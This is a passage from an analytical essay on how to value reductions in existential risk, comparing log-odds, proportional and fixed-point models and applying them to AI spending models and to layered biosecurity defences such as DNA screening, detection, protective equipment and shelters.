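At a baseline risk of 50%, the normal and logistic distributions differ by about two percentage points, and it would take a great deal of data to tell them apart. At higher risks, they differ more in how much the same work multiplies the chance of survival. At 99% risk, the work triples that chance under the normal distribution, multiplies it by 2.2 under the logistic, and raises it by only about 6% under the Cauchy. When the chance of survival is one in a million, the work multiplies it by eight under the normal distribution and by 2.25 under the logistic.

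So the claim that work is worth a constant number of bits is least secure at extreme baselines, where Yudkowsky wanted to use it, and safer between about 20% and 80%. Christiano's example spans both regions, and the pessimist in it could have moved to either 97% or 98.9% without contradiction.

People can also be pessimistic for a reason that no bell-shaped distribution captures. Suppose someone thinks the alignment problem has only a 1.25% chance of being soluble in time, and that the risk is 20% if it is. Their total risk is 99%. A discovery that lowers the risk in the soluble case from 20% to 10% raises their chance of survival from 1% to 1.125%, an eighth of the gain in Christiano's example. Someone else might put the risk at 99% because they think the problem is soluble but humanity is far behind, and then the discovery might well double the chance of survival. Two people with the same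 estimate of the risk can therefore expect different numbers of bits from the same work.

### Several thresholds, or none

The model mostly still works without a sharp threshold, which sounds implausible because better methods might only make survival more likely, not guarantee it. If survival also depends on luck, bad luck has the same effect as a higher threshold and can be added to the uncertainty about T. Any curve on which the chance of survival rises steadily with quality, from 0% to 100%, is equivalent to some distribution of thresholds. The shape of the curve therefore matters more than whether the threshold is sharp, and the model rules out only work that makes survival less likely.

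Having to pass several thresholds is a bigger difficulty. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* suggests that any workable plan for surviving AI will probably need several things to go right. Suppose there are two independent problems, each with a 20% chance of defeating humanity, for a total risk of 36%. Halving the odds of failure on one lowers the total to 28.9%, a reduction of only about half a bit. If the other problem carries a 90% risk, the same work lowers the total from 92% to 91.1%, about a sixth of a bit. A general improvement that halves the odds of failure on both 20% problems lowers the total risk by slightly more than one bit.

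A claim in bits, like Christiano's, therefore has to be about a particular risk. If other dangers exist, a one-bit shift in the risk from AI shifts total existential risk by less than one bit, and the greater those dangers are, the smaller the shift in the total. How well alignment work fits a single-threshold model is a separate question.

### Log-odds as a goal

One critic of Yudkowsky's proposal objected that maximising expected log-odds is different from maximising the chance of survival. Suppose humanity can choose between a sure 0.5% chance of survival and a 50/50 gamble between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The gamble gives an overall chance of 0.55%, so it is better. But its expected log-odds of survival are −8.3 bits, compared with −7.6 for the sure option. Someone who maximised expected log-odds would turn down the gamble and make extinction more likely.

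The ranking also depends on when the gamble resolves. Before anyone knows the result, the chance of survival is 0.55%, or −7.5 bits, which beats the sure option. Once people expect to learn the result, the average log-odds drop to −8.3 bits. Learning the result makes things worse by this measure, so someone maximising log-odds would have a reason to avoid research into how bad the situation is.

Reasoning in log-odds makes people too cautious when survival is unlikely but too willing to gamble when it is likely. Offered a guaranteed 99.5% chance of survival or a coin flip between 99% and 99.9%, the same person would take the coin flip, although it lowers the overall chance to 99.45%.

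Yudkowsky replied that the long-run goal is the probability of survival, and that log-odds are a short-run guide. He compared this to a gambler who expects many more chances to bet. The gambler shouldn't accept a 51% chance of doubling the bankroll against a 49% chance of losing all of it, because going broke would also rule out the later bets. Yudkowsky argued that people working on a nearly hopeless problem should likewise collect gains that will combine with later ones.

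The critic answered that anyone who expected a series of such gains should already be more optimistic. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% before any of ten projects, each worth one bit. The first project raises it to 0.2%, and the tenth raises it from 34% to 51%. The tenth adds more than a hundred times as many percentage points as the first, although any of the ten could have come last. But someone who is confident that all ten will happen should put the chance of survival at 51% now, because the baseline includes the work that other people will do. Cancelling any one project would then lower the chance to 34%, so each is worth about 17 points. Someone who expects none of the other nine to happen should value a single project at 0.1 points.

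An analyst can still use log-odds to describe what a project does. As another reader pointed out, people measure their wealth in dollars without believing that every dollar does them the same amount of good. The analyst can use the shift in bits to work out the new risk, subtract it from the old one, and multiply the difference by the continuation value, C.

As with shares, an analyst who is unsure of the baseline risk has to convert the reduction to percentage points before averaging. Suppose the analyst thinks the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 99%, and that a project would halve the odds in either case. The project would remove 8.9 percentage points in the first case and 1.0 in the second, an average of 4.9. Halving the odds at the average risk of 59.5% would instead give a reduction of 17 points, more than three times the correct figure.

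Howes wanted a single scale that would both describe the risk and show what a reduction is worth, so that people would spend as much to move from x to x − 1 as from x − 1 to x − 2. Log-odds fail that test if the danger is confined to this century, because a one-bit reduction is worth far more near 50% than near 1% or 99%. Percentage points pass, but they don't stretch out the differences between very small risks as log-odds do, which was part of what attracted him to log-odds. Halving the risk isn't a fixed step in log-odds either, since going from 2% to 1% is about one bit and going from 90% to 45% is about three and a half. Howes notes that no scale can make every halving an equal step and also extend without limit at both ends, because 100% is only one halving away from 50%. He ends by wondering whether it would be better to keep probabilities and outcomes separate, as the formula (r −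 r′) × C does.

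## What extra spending buys when risk is high or low

Funders choose how much to spend, and the fall in risk depends on what that money achieves. To compare biosecurity with AI safety, an analyst therefore needs to know how much the same budget would reduce risk from different starting levels. Cutting risk from 20% to 10% might cost more than cutting it from 2% to 1%, as in the objection Thorstad considered, or it might cost the same or less.

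### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a single danger from AI that either kills everyone about ten years from now or never does. If each of N people spends x on prevention, the risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and α measures how effective spending is. The removable share, φ, is the fraction of this risk that unlimited spending could eliminate. With no spending, the exponential equals 1 and the two terms add up to δ₀. As spending grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving (1 − φ)δ₀.

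Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, and assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Spending one year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, spending a second lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

Subtracting δ(x) from δ₀ gives the cut in risk, δ₀ × φ × (1 − e^(−αNx)). A given budget therefore removes the same share of the risk whatever the starting level, with diminishing returns as the budget grows. If all of the risk were removable, halving it would cost one year's GDP whether it started at 20% or 2%. This result follows from the form of the equation, in which δ₀ multiplies everything, and Jones chose that form rather than estimating it from data.

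### How much to spend

In the model, people should keep spending until a little more safety is worth no more to them than the consumption they give up for it:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the benefit of a little more consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from a little more spending, and βV, which replaces the continuation value C, is the discounted value of the rest of a person's life. Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, and leaves future generations out of the main calculation.

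Because each dollar removes a share of the risk, it removes more percentage points when the risk is high, so people should spend more. The last column of the table shows the case where money removes a fixed amount instead. The risk is then δ₀ − g(x), where g(x) is the number of percentage points that a budget of x removes. Its slope, −g′(x), doesn't contain δ₀, so the condition doesn't depend on the starting risk. The column uses the cut that Jones's formula gives at 1% as g(x).

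| Starting risk | Jones's optimal spending, % of GDP a year | Risk left | Points removed | Optimal spending if money removes fixed amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 0.11 | 15.8% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% | 0.33 | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 0.80 | 15.8% |

Under the fixed-amount rule, people would spend 15.8% of GDP at any starting risk above 0.33%. Below that level, they would eliminate the risk by spending less. For instance, they would spend 10% of GDP a year to eliminate a risk of 0.25%.

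The table also shows how a proportional rule can produce cuts that are more than proportional. A given budget removes the same share of the risk at every baseline, but people choose a bigger budget when the risk is higher, so they remove 22% of a 0.5% risk and 40% of a 2% risk.

The pattern in the table is more reliable than the spending levels, which look about ten times too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person at Jones's figure of $85,000 a year. This lowers each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The paper's introduction suggests that 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate for avoiding a 1% risk completely, so 15.8% a year seems too high a price for avoiding a third of that risk.

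The condition seems to count the cost of one year of spending but the effect of ten. Counting the cost of all ten years has the same effect as dividing the starting risk by ten. The budgets of 8.3%, 15.8% and 23.2% would then be optimal at starting risks of 5%, 10% and 20%. At a starting risk of 1%, the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so people who cared only about their own lives should spend nothing. Giving weight to future generations would justify spending at lower risks.

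Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in a third of the runs. Jones repeated these results in a January 2026 interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), but they depend on the same condition.

### The part of a risk that money can reach

Suppose two people both put a risk at 20% and agree that a programme would halve whatever part of it is removable. One thinks the whole risk is removable, and expects the programme to cut it by 10 percentage points. The other thinks 18 of the 20 points cannot be removed, and expects a cut of 1 point. Their estimates of the programme's value differ tenfold because they disagree about how much of the risk is removable.

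In Jones's condition for optimal spending, φ (the removable share of the risk) and δ₀ (the starting risk) appear only as a product, so optimal spending depends on how many percentage points of risk can be removed, not on the total risk. At a starting risk of 1%, optimal spending is 5.9% of GDP when φ is 0.2, 15.8% when it is 0.5, and 20.8% when it is 0.8. The optimal budget is the same for a 20% risk that is one-tenth removable as for a 2% risk that is wholly removable, because each dollar removes the same number of points from both.

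The same formula can therefore produce either rule. The programme removes a fixed amount of risk if only the part it cannot reduce grows, and a fixed share if both parts grow in proportion. The same is true of closing one route to catastrophe.

Nobody has measured φ for AI, or how effective the spending would be. In the simulations, Jones lets φ range from 0 to 1 and assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0% and 99% of the removable risk. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, questions whether spending on safety can be separated from decisions about AI development, since most proposed safety measures affect development too. If it can't, the same money may also change δ₀.

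The same spending can reduce risk by very different amounts depending on the cause. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, puts the chance that an asteroid destroys all or a large part of the United States at about 2.4 in a million per year without any defences. American spending of about $3 billion, which included a successful test of deflecting an asteroid in 2022, may have halved that risk permanently, a cut of 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. In Jones's model, $3 billion would cut AI risk by only about 0.00003 percentage points.

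The asteroid spending therefore removed about 35 times as many percentage points from a risk about 400 times smaller. The comparison is rough, since the halving is Chevalier's guess and the AI figure depends on Jones's assumed values. But the gap has a plausible explanation: engineers know what to build, and with several years' warning a space agency may eventually be able to deflect an asteroid almost every time, so nearly all of that risk is removable. An analyst who assumed that a given sum removes the same share of every risk would badly underrate asteroid defence.

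### Equal sums or equal doublings

In Jones's model, each additional sum of the same size removes the same share of the removable risk that remains. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats safety research similarly. A stock of safety knowledge, S, multiplies the monthly hazard of an AI catastrophe by e^(−S), so each halving of the hazard takes the same amount of research. In Gan's scenario, a halving takes 2.9 months if an AI company devotes all its computing power to safety. Reducing a hazard from 57 times the regulator's limit to the limit itself takes 5.8 halvings, or about 17 months. As with repeated attempts, halving the monthly hazard reduces the total risk by less than half. Gan derives these figures from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the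 hazard.

Other economists assume that each doubling of effort removes the same share of the remaining risk. In these constant-elasticity models, a 1% increase in effort always changes the risk by the same percentage. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* describes an early version of Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth model, in which the risk is proportional to H^(−b), where H is the output of safety goods and b is a constant. Doubling H multiplies the risk by 2^(−b), so if b is 1, the risk halves.

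If b is 1, cutting a risk from 20% to 10% takes one doubling of spending, and so does cutting it from 2% to 1%, but a doubling costs as much as people are already spending. Suppose two fields each have a budget of $100 million, with one risk at 20% and the other, which was always smaller, at 2%. Halving either one costs another $100 million. But if the second risk was also 20% when its budget was $100 million, bringing it down to 2% took a budget of $1 billion, and the next halving costs another $1 billion. With Jones's curve and a wholly removable risk, the later halving would cost no more than the first. The cost of halving a low risk therefore depends on whether the risk started low or was reduced by spending, and on which curve is right.

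*Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* warns that there is little evidence for the constant-elasticity formula and that b could change as technology matures. Today's safety measures may be weak compared with later ones, in which case an estimate of b made now would be too pessimistic.

In the later version of the model, from *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), risk depends on how much consumption society gives up for safety. At any given level of technology, risk is proportional to s^β, where s is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner require β to be above 1, so that returns diminish. If β is 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption removes 19% of the risk, and the next tenth removes another 17% of the original risk.

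To find a realistic β, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a cost-benefit analysis by Shulman and Thornley, who estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would lower the decade's existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner convert this reduction into a share of the risk, 5.4%, and apply it without taking a view on the true baseline. They are willing to trust a judgement about how often disease monitoring would contain a dangerous outbreak without judging how often such outbreaks will arise.

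If the decade's risk is really 20%, then under the proportional reading $400 billion removes about 1.1 points, eleven times as much as the original estimate. If the risk is 0.2%, it removes about 0.01 points, a ninth as much. This scaling is sound if outbreaks are simply more or less frequent than Shulman and Thornley supposed, but not if the extra risk comes from sources that the spending wouldn't affect.

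The $400 billion is about 0.064% of the world's consumption over the decade, which implies a β of at least 87. At that value, spending 1% of consumption would remove 58% of the risk. In Jones's baseline case, spending 1% of GDP for ten years removes about 3%. Spending removes a share of the risk in both models, but the shares differ almost twentyfold. Trammell and Aschenbrenner caution that their calculation gives no reason to think the elasticity is constant, so extending it from 0.064% of consumption to 1% may be unreasonable. Jones's 3% is no better supported by evidence than the 58%.

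### Tractability as a share of the problem

Many people who compare causes never write down such a curve, but use a formula that makes proportional cuts the natural default. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good done by an extra dollar is the product of three terms:

- scale, the good done by solving the whole problem;
- solvability, or tractability, the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve;
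- neglectedness, the proportional increase in resources that an extra dollar represents.

For an existential risk confined to this century, the scale is r × C. Suppose a 20% risk and a 2% risk each receive $100 million a year, and an analyst puts the solvability of both at 10%. Doubling each budget would then reduce the larger risk by 2 percentage points and the smaller by 0.2, so the larger risk would score ten times as high.

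The formula doesn't require this. If a doubling would remove 0.2 points from either risk, the larger one has a solvability of 1%, and the two scores are equal. But the analyst has to remember to lower the solvability when the baseline risk is higher, and rules of thumb discourage this. When 80,000 Hours replaced an earlier qualitative score with this definition, it suggested that a doubling might reduce the damage by 10–100% where progress is easy and by 1% where it is slow. An analyst who enters 10% because a field seems "easy" has assumed a proportional cut, perhaps without noticing.

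Solvability also describes only the effect of the next increase in resources. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest* gives an extreme example in which one person thinks each extra worker is ten times as useful as a second person does, but expects the gains to run out after about a hundred more workers. The second person may want humanity to invest about 10,000 times as much in total as the first. Jones's results show a smaller difference in the same direction. Optimal spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to 12.5% if spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, because people can stop sooner.

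### Whether high risks are neglected

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord argued that reducing existential risk is worthwhile whether the risk is high or low. If it is low, the future is long, so each percentage point of risk removed protects more. If it is high, people have probably neglected it, so an extra dollar should reduce it by more.

Constant-elasticity models support the claim about neglect. If the risk r is proportional to H^(−b), an extra dollar lowers it by b × r/H, which is large when the risk is high and the budget small. In the earlier case, a field cut its risk from 20% to 2% by raising its budget from $100 million to $1 billion. An extra dollar at the $100 million budget removes a hundred times as many percentage points of risk as one at the $1 billion budget, and ten times as large a share of the remaining risk.

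A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum names two conditions that the argument needs. One is that the funder can supply whatever is scarce. If a treaty is stuck for lack of political support, hiring more researchers won't help, however few there are. The other is diminishing returns. Suppose a drug that would halve the pandemic risk costs $1 billion to develop. An extra $50 million achieves nothing for a project that has raised $100 million and will raise no more, but it completes one that has raised $950 million. Where effort must pass a minimum, the neglected project can be the worse buy. (If nobody knows the minimum, the expected gain depends on where it probably lies, as in a threshold model.)

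The reply illustrates this with a model in which yearly risk follows the tail of a bell curve. Doubling one input in a thinly staffed field lowers the risk from 31% to 24%, which lengthens the expected future from 3.2 years to 4.2. In a field with forty times as many workers, doubling the money lowers the risk from 0.08% to 0.0004%, which lengthens the expected future from about 1,300 years to 256,000. These lengths assume that the lower risk lasts forever. If the danger lasts only a year, doubling does much more good in the thinly staffed field, where it cuts the risk by 7 percentage points, compared with less than 0.1 in the larger field.

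A risk can also stay high because the problem is hard, in which case a large budget may already have failed to reduce it. Figures on current spending help to distinguish this from neglect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020, though they think this leaves out a lot of spending that also helps. Chevalier reports that the United States spent about $300 million on planetary defence in 2025 alone, against a danger that Ord considers one of the smallest. These budgets suggest that spending has not been in line with the size of the risks, which supports Ord's claim that the larger ones are neglected, but they don't show how much of those larger risks more money could remove.

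## Biosecurity and threats that must pass several defences

An engineered pathogen would have to get past several barriers to end humanity. Someone must make and release it, the epidemic must outrun attempts to contain it, and the disease must then reach almost everyone, including people in remote places. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), call the corresponding defences prevention, response and resilience. They write the probability that a threat causes extinction as

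p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that it gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then causes extinction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 20% over the century, g is 30% and e is 10%. The extinction risk is then 0.6%, and halving any one factor lowers it to 0.3%. The effect of cutting a factor by ten percentage points depends on the layer. Such a cut removes 0.3 percentage points of extinction risk at prevention (0.1 × g × e), 0.2 at response and all 0.6 at resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which factor they can halve the most times, rather than which one they can cut by the most percentage points.

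Elga and colleagues showed that when humanity faces several separate risks, cutting one of them by a given number of percentage points does the most good if it is the risk humanity is least likely to survive. When a threat must pass several layers of defence, cutting one layer's chance of failure by the same number of points does the most good at the layer that is already strongest. The results differ because humanity must survive every separate risk but needs only one layer to stop a given threat.

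The model also changes what a fixed amount means. The table compares halving c with cutting it by ten points.

| Situation | Extinction risk | After halving c | After cutting c by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 20%, g = 30%, e = 10% | 0.60% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| Lower e (1%) | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Higher c (40%) | 1.20% | 0.60% | 0.90% |

The two rules still give the same result in the second row. Cutting c by a fixed amount removes the same share of the extinction risk whatever the values of g and e, because these other layers multiply the risk by the same amount before and after the cut. The rules give different results only when the baseline differs at the layer where the measure acts.

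Forecasters who disagree about extinction risk can disagree mostly about one layer of defence. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) in a 2022 tournament put the risk of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 0.8% and the risk of extinction at 0.01%. The median biorisk expert gave 3% and 1%. Dividing extinction by catastrophe gives an e of roughly 1% for the superforecasters and 33% for the experts. The groups differ a hundredfold about extinction but less than fourfold about catastrophe. They could therefore agree that a preventive measure removes a third of extinction risk but disagree greatly about how many percentage points that is.

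Cotton-Barratt and colleagues caution that factors close to 100% may be much harder to halve than small ones. Once a large asteroid has struck, for example, the damage is almost certain to be global, so they would spend money on deflection and food supplies instead of on the response layer. For a pathogen that spreads silently for weeks, g might be 95%. A response programme that halves the odds of failure would lower that g only to about 90%, removing 5% of the extinction risk, whereas it would lower a g of 30% to about 18%, removing 41%.

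### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether an order matches a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer is legitimate. This screening acts on c. If it stops a given fraction of attackers, and attacks are rare, it removes about the same share of the risk however many attackers there are. This is the causal argument for shares, but it assumes that blocked attackers give up.

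*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes a model without that assumption. In the model, an attacker may be deterred, be caught, or try another supplier. Raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing. The benefit grows quickly only above 50–60%, and the strategy's target is more than 80% by 2030.

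A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose an attacker tries up to three suppliers at random, and those that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders. The chance that all three refuse is 0.07% if a tenth of suppliers screen, 0.6% if a fifth do, 9% if half do and 37% if four-fifths do. But if the first refusal led to an arrest, screening would stop 9%, 18%, 45% and 72% of attackers, in proportion to coverage. The value of early gains in coverage therefore depends on what happens after a refusal. IFP's comparison of screening to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars, fits the case with arrests. Thefts fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, though fewer than 2% of cars carried it, because thieves couldn't tell which cars would lead the police to them.

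Attackers may also find a route that screening doesn't cover. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order above a minimum length. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who worries that the policy leaves open other ways of obtaining dangerous pathogens. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful about coverage abroad, since American market rules might push foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty.

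Suppose 60% of attackers would use a guarded route, and screening blocks 80% of those who do. If everyone it blocks gives up, it removes 48% of the risk from attacks. If half of them succeed by another route, it removes 24%, and if all of them do, it removes nothing. Nobody looks for another way to cause an accident that has been prevented, so estimates of the share removed should carry over better for measures against accidents than for measures against attacks.

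The share can also change over time. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, believes technical advances have already made the usual form of screening not enough by itself. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that the organisation is working on improved methods, but would give screening lower priority if it became much less robust.

A British cost-benefit analysis, which IFP cites, found that mandatory screening would return £3.50 in avoided pandemic damage for every £1 spent. If screening removes a fixed share of the risk, that return falls below £1 when pandemics are less than about 29% as likely as the analysis assumed. The analysis covers ordinary damage to health and the economy, so it does not directly estimate the effect on extinction risk.

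### Early detection

Early detection acts on g. If an epidemic doubles every five days, finding it ten days sooner leaves a quarter as many cases to contain. That is a fixed share of the cases but not of the risk, because containment works only while health services can handle the number of cases, as in a threshold model. Starting with 500 cases instead of 2,000 might make containment possible, while starting with 500,000 instead of 2 million probably would not. Detection also needs a prompt response, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend having plans ready.

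In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) based their $250 billion figure on a century-long programme to bring human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that such standards would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie applied the same 20% reduction to deaths from bioterrorism and biological warfare. They assumed that existential risk would fall by only 1%, because they reasoned that anyone who made a pathogen capable of causing extinction would probably have designed it to overcome medical countermeasures.

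The 1% is a deliberately cautious assumption that isn't based on any measurement. The reasoning behind it also fits some of their baselines better than others. One of their sources is a 2008 survey in which the median risk of extinction before 2100 was 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. Natural pandemics aren't designed to defeat medicine, so the programme might remove a larger share of the risk from them. If it removed 20% of the natural risk and 1% of the engineered risk, it would cut them by 0.01 and 0.02 percentage points respectively. The engineered risk is forty times the natural risk, but the cut to it would be only twice as large.

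### Protective equipment

In an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Snyder-Beattie proposed stockpiling equipment to protect whole populations from airborne disease. If the price fell to $10 a person, equipment with a 20-year shelf life would cost 50 cents per person per year, or about $170 million a year for the United States.

Such equipment doesn't depend on recognising the pathogen, so it could work equally well against natural and engineered airborne diseases. It acts mainly on g, though it might also lower e by keeping farms and power stations running. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. Blocking 60% of transmission lowers this to 1.2 and the epidemic keeps growing, while blocking 70% lowers it to 0.9 and the epidemic dies out. If each would infect only two others, blocking 60% is enough.

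Blocking a fixed share of transmission therefore doesn't remove a fixed share of g. Suppose the average number of people each case infects is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 6. Equipment that blocks half of transmission stops a fifth of epidemics, and equipment that blocks three-quarters stops three-fifths. If pathogens become more contagious, the same equipment stops a smaller share of epidemics.

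### Shelters

A shelter that can support itself for years can act on e for several threats at once, including a pandemic and the failed harvests after an asteroid strike. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention Nick Beckstead's doubt that new shelters would add much protection, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already offer some.

How much a new shelter reduces e depends on how often it would survive when everything else had failed. Suppose e is 10% without the shelter. If the shelter would survive in 80% of those cases, e falls to 2%. If whatever kills a submarine crew usually kills the people in a shelter too, the shelter might survive in only 10% of them, and e falls to 9%.

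This is a reason to expect a shelter to remove a smaller share of the risk when the baseline is lower. Someone who thinks that only one global pandemic in eighty would cause extinction already expects many survivors. The pandemics that would still cause extinction are those that reach even the most isolated groups, and they might reach a shelter too. Someone who puts e at a third probably expects existing refuges to fail more easily, so a new one could make more difference. A shelter may also prevent extinction without preventing an existential catastrophe, if its occupants never rebuild a civilisation.

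### Ending one line of research

Some laboratories have modified viruses in ways that could make them more dangerous in a pandemic. Stopping that work would close one route to catastrophe, so it should remove a roughly fixed amount of total risk.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's second model estimates the risk from this route. It starts from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research is American. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary. The resulting risk of existential catastrophe over a century is between 0.00016% and 0.008%.

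Ending all such research would therefore remove at most 0.008 percentage points of risk. That is 8% of the biological risk for someone who puts the total at 0.1%, and less than 0.3% for someone who puts it at 3%. The reduction would be smaller if people who wanted to misuse the research found another method, since misuse accounts for half of the figure. A ban in the United States alone would affect at most a quarter of the risk from this research, and might achieve nothing if the work moved abroad.

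### What experts expect from safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then revised their estimates for thirteen scenarios in which large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had gained some capability, and for cases in which governments and companies had adopted safeguards.

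The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year without assuming any particular scenario. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, which OpenAI's o3 model had done by April 2025. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the estimate was 1.25%. It fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if, in that same scenario, AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against misuse, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers.

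The safeguards therefore remove 0.85 percentage points, or 68% of the total. If 0.3% is the risk without AI assistance, AI adds 0.95 points, and the safeguards remove 89% of that increase. The 0.3% may include a little AI risk, but most experts expected these capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The table applies each of these descriptions to other baselines.

| Situation | Before safeguards | Minus 0.85 points | Minus 68% of the total | Minus 89% of the AI excess |
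|---|---|---|---|---|
| The median expert | 1.25% | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| Risk without AI is 1% | 1.95% | 1.10% | 0.62% | 1.10% |
| AI adds 3 points | 3.30% | 2.45% | 1.06% | 0.62% |
| All risks a tenth as large | 0.125% | impossible | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The share of the excess removed should carry over to other baselines best for safeguards on AI models, because they act only on attackers who use AI. Screening can also stop attackers who don't. If the package stopped no unassisted attacks, it must have removed 89% of the excess to lower the risk to 0.4%. If it stopped a third of them, it must have removed about 79%. If it was equally effective against both kinds of attack, it removed 68% of each. To use the estimate at another baseline, an analyst would need experts to judge the two measures separately.

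A later survey supports splitting the risk in this way. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters about a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it doesn't show how much later models help.

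The forecasters also estimated the risk for three possible results of a repeat trial. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. These estimates lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of success. In effect, the forecasters expect a fixed risk of 0.2% from other sources, plus a risk proportional to what novices can do. A safeguard that halved the novices' success would halve only the second part.

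The size of that part is uncertain. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI assistance could raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Removing 89% of that increase would leave about 0.24%, while removing 68% of the total risk would leave 0.32%.

None of these estimates is for extinction. A safeguard that prevents 68% of large epidemics removes 68% of the extinction risk only if the remaining epidemics are no more dangerous than the ones it prevents. Suppose 90% of attackers are novices, whose epidemics have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, and 10% are experts, whose epidemics have a 2% chance. If safeguards stop 75% of the novices and 5% of the experts, they prevent 68% of the epidemics but only 27% of the extinction risk.

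### When layers fail together

The formula p = c × g × e still holds in that example, because g and e are defined as chances given that the earlier layers have failed. The mistake is to assume that a measure can lower c without changing g or e. The safeguards stop mostly novices, so the remaining attackers are more dangerous on average, and an epidemic that does occur is more likely to cause extinction.

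A single event can also weaken several layers at once. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway after an attack at another airport had diverted traffic there. The congestion prevented controllers from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. A global catastrophe might leave humanity exposed to a second one it could otherwise have survived. Defences can also interfere with one another, and travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, might slow research on a treatment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such interactions out of their model.

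Suppose a threat has a 10% chance of arriving during a major war, when each of the three layers has an 80% chance of failing. In peacetime, each has a 10% chance of failing. On average, each layer fails 17% of the time, and multiplying the three averages gives an extinction risk of 0.5%. The true figure is 5.2%, more than ten times as high, because almost all the danger comes from wartime, when all three layers are likely to fail together.

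In this example, halving the failure rate of prevention in peacetime lowers the average failure rate from 17% to 12.5%, but removes less than 1% of the extinction risk. Halving it in wartime lowers the average only to 13%, but removes 49% of the risk. A trial of the two measures under average conditions would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

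## Alignment research and AI governance

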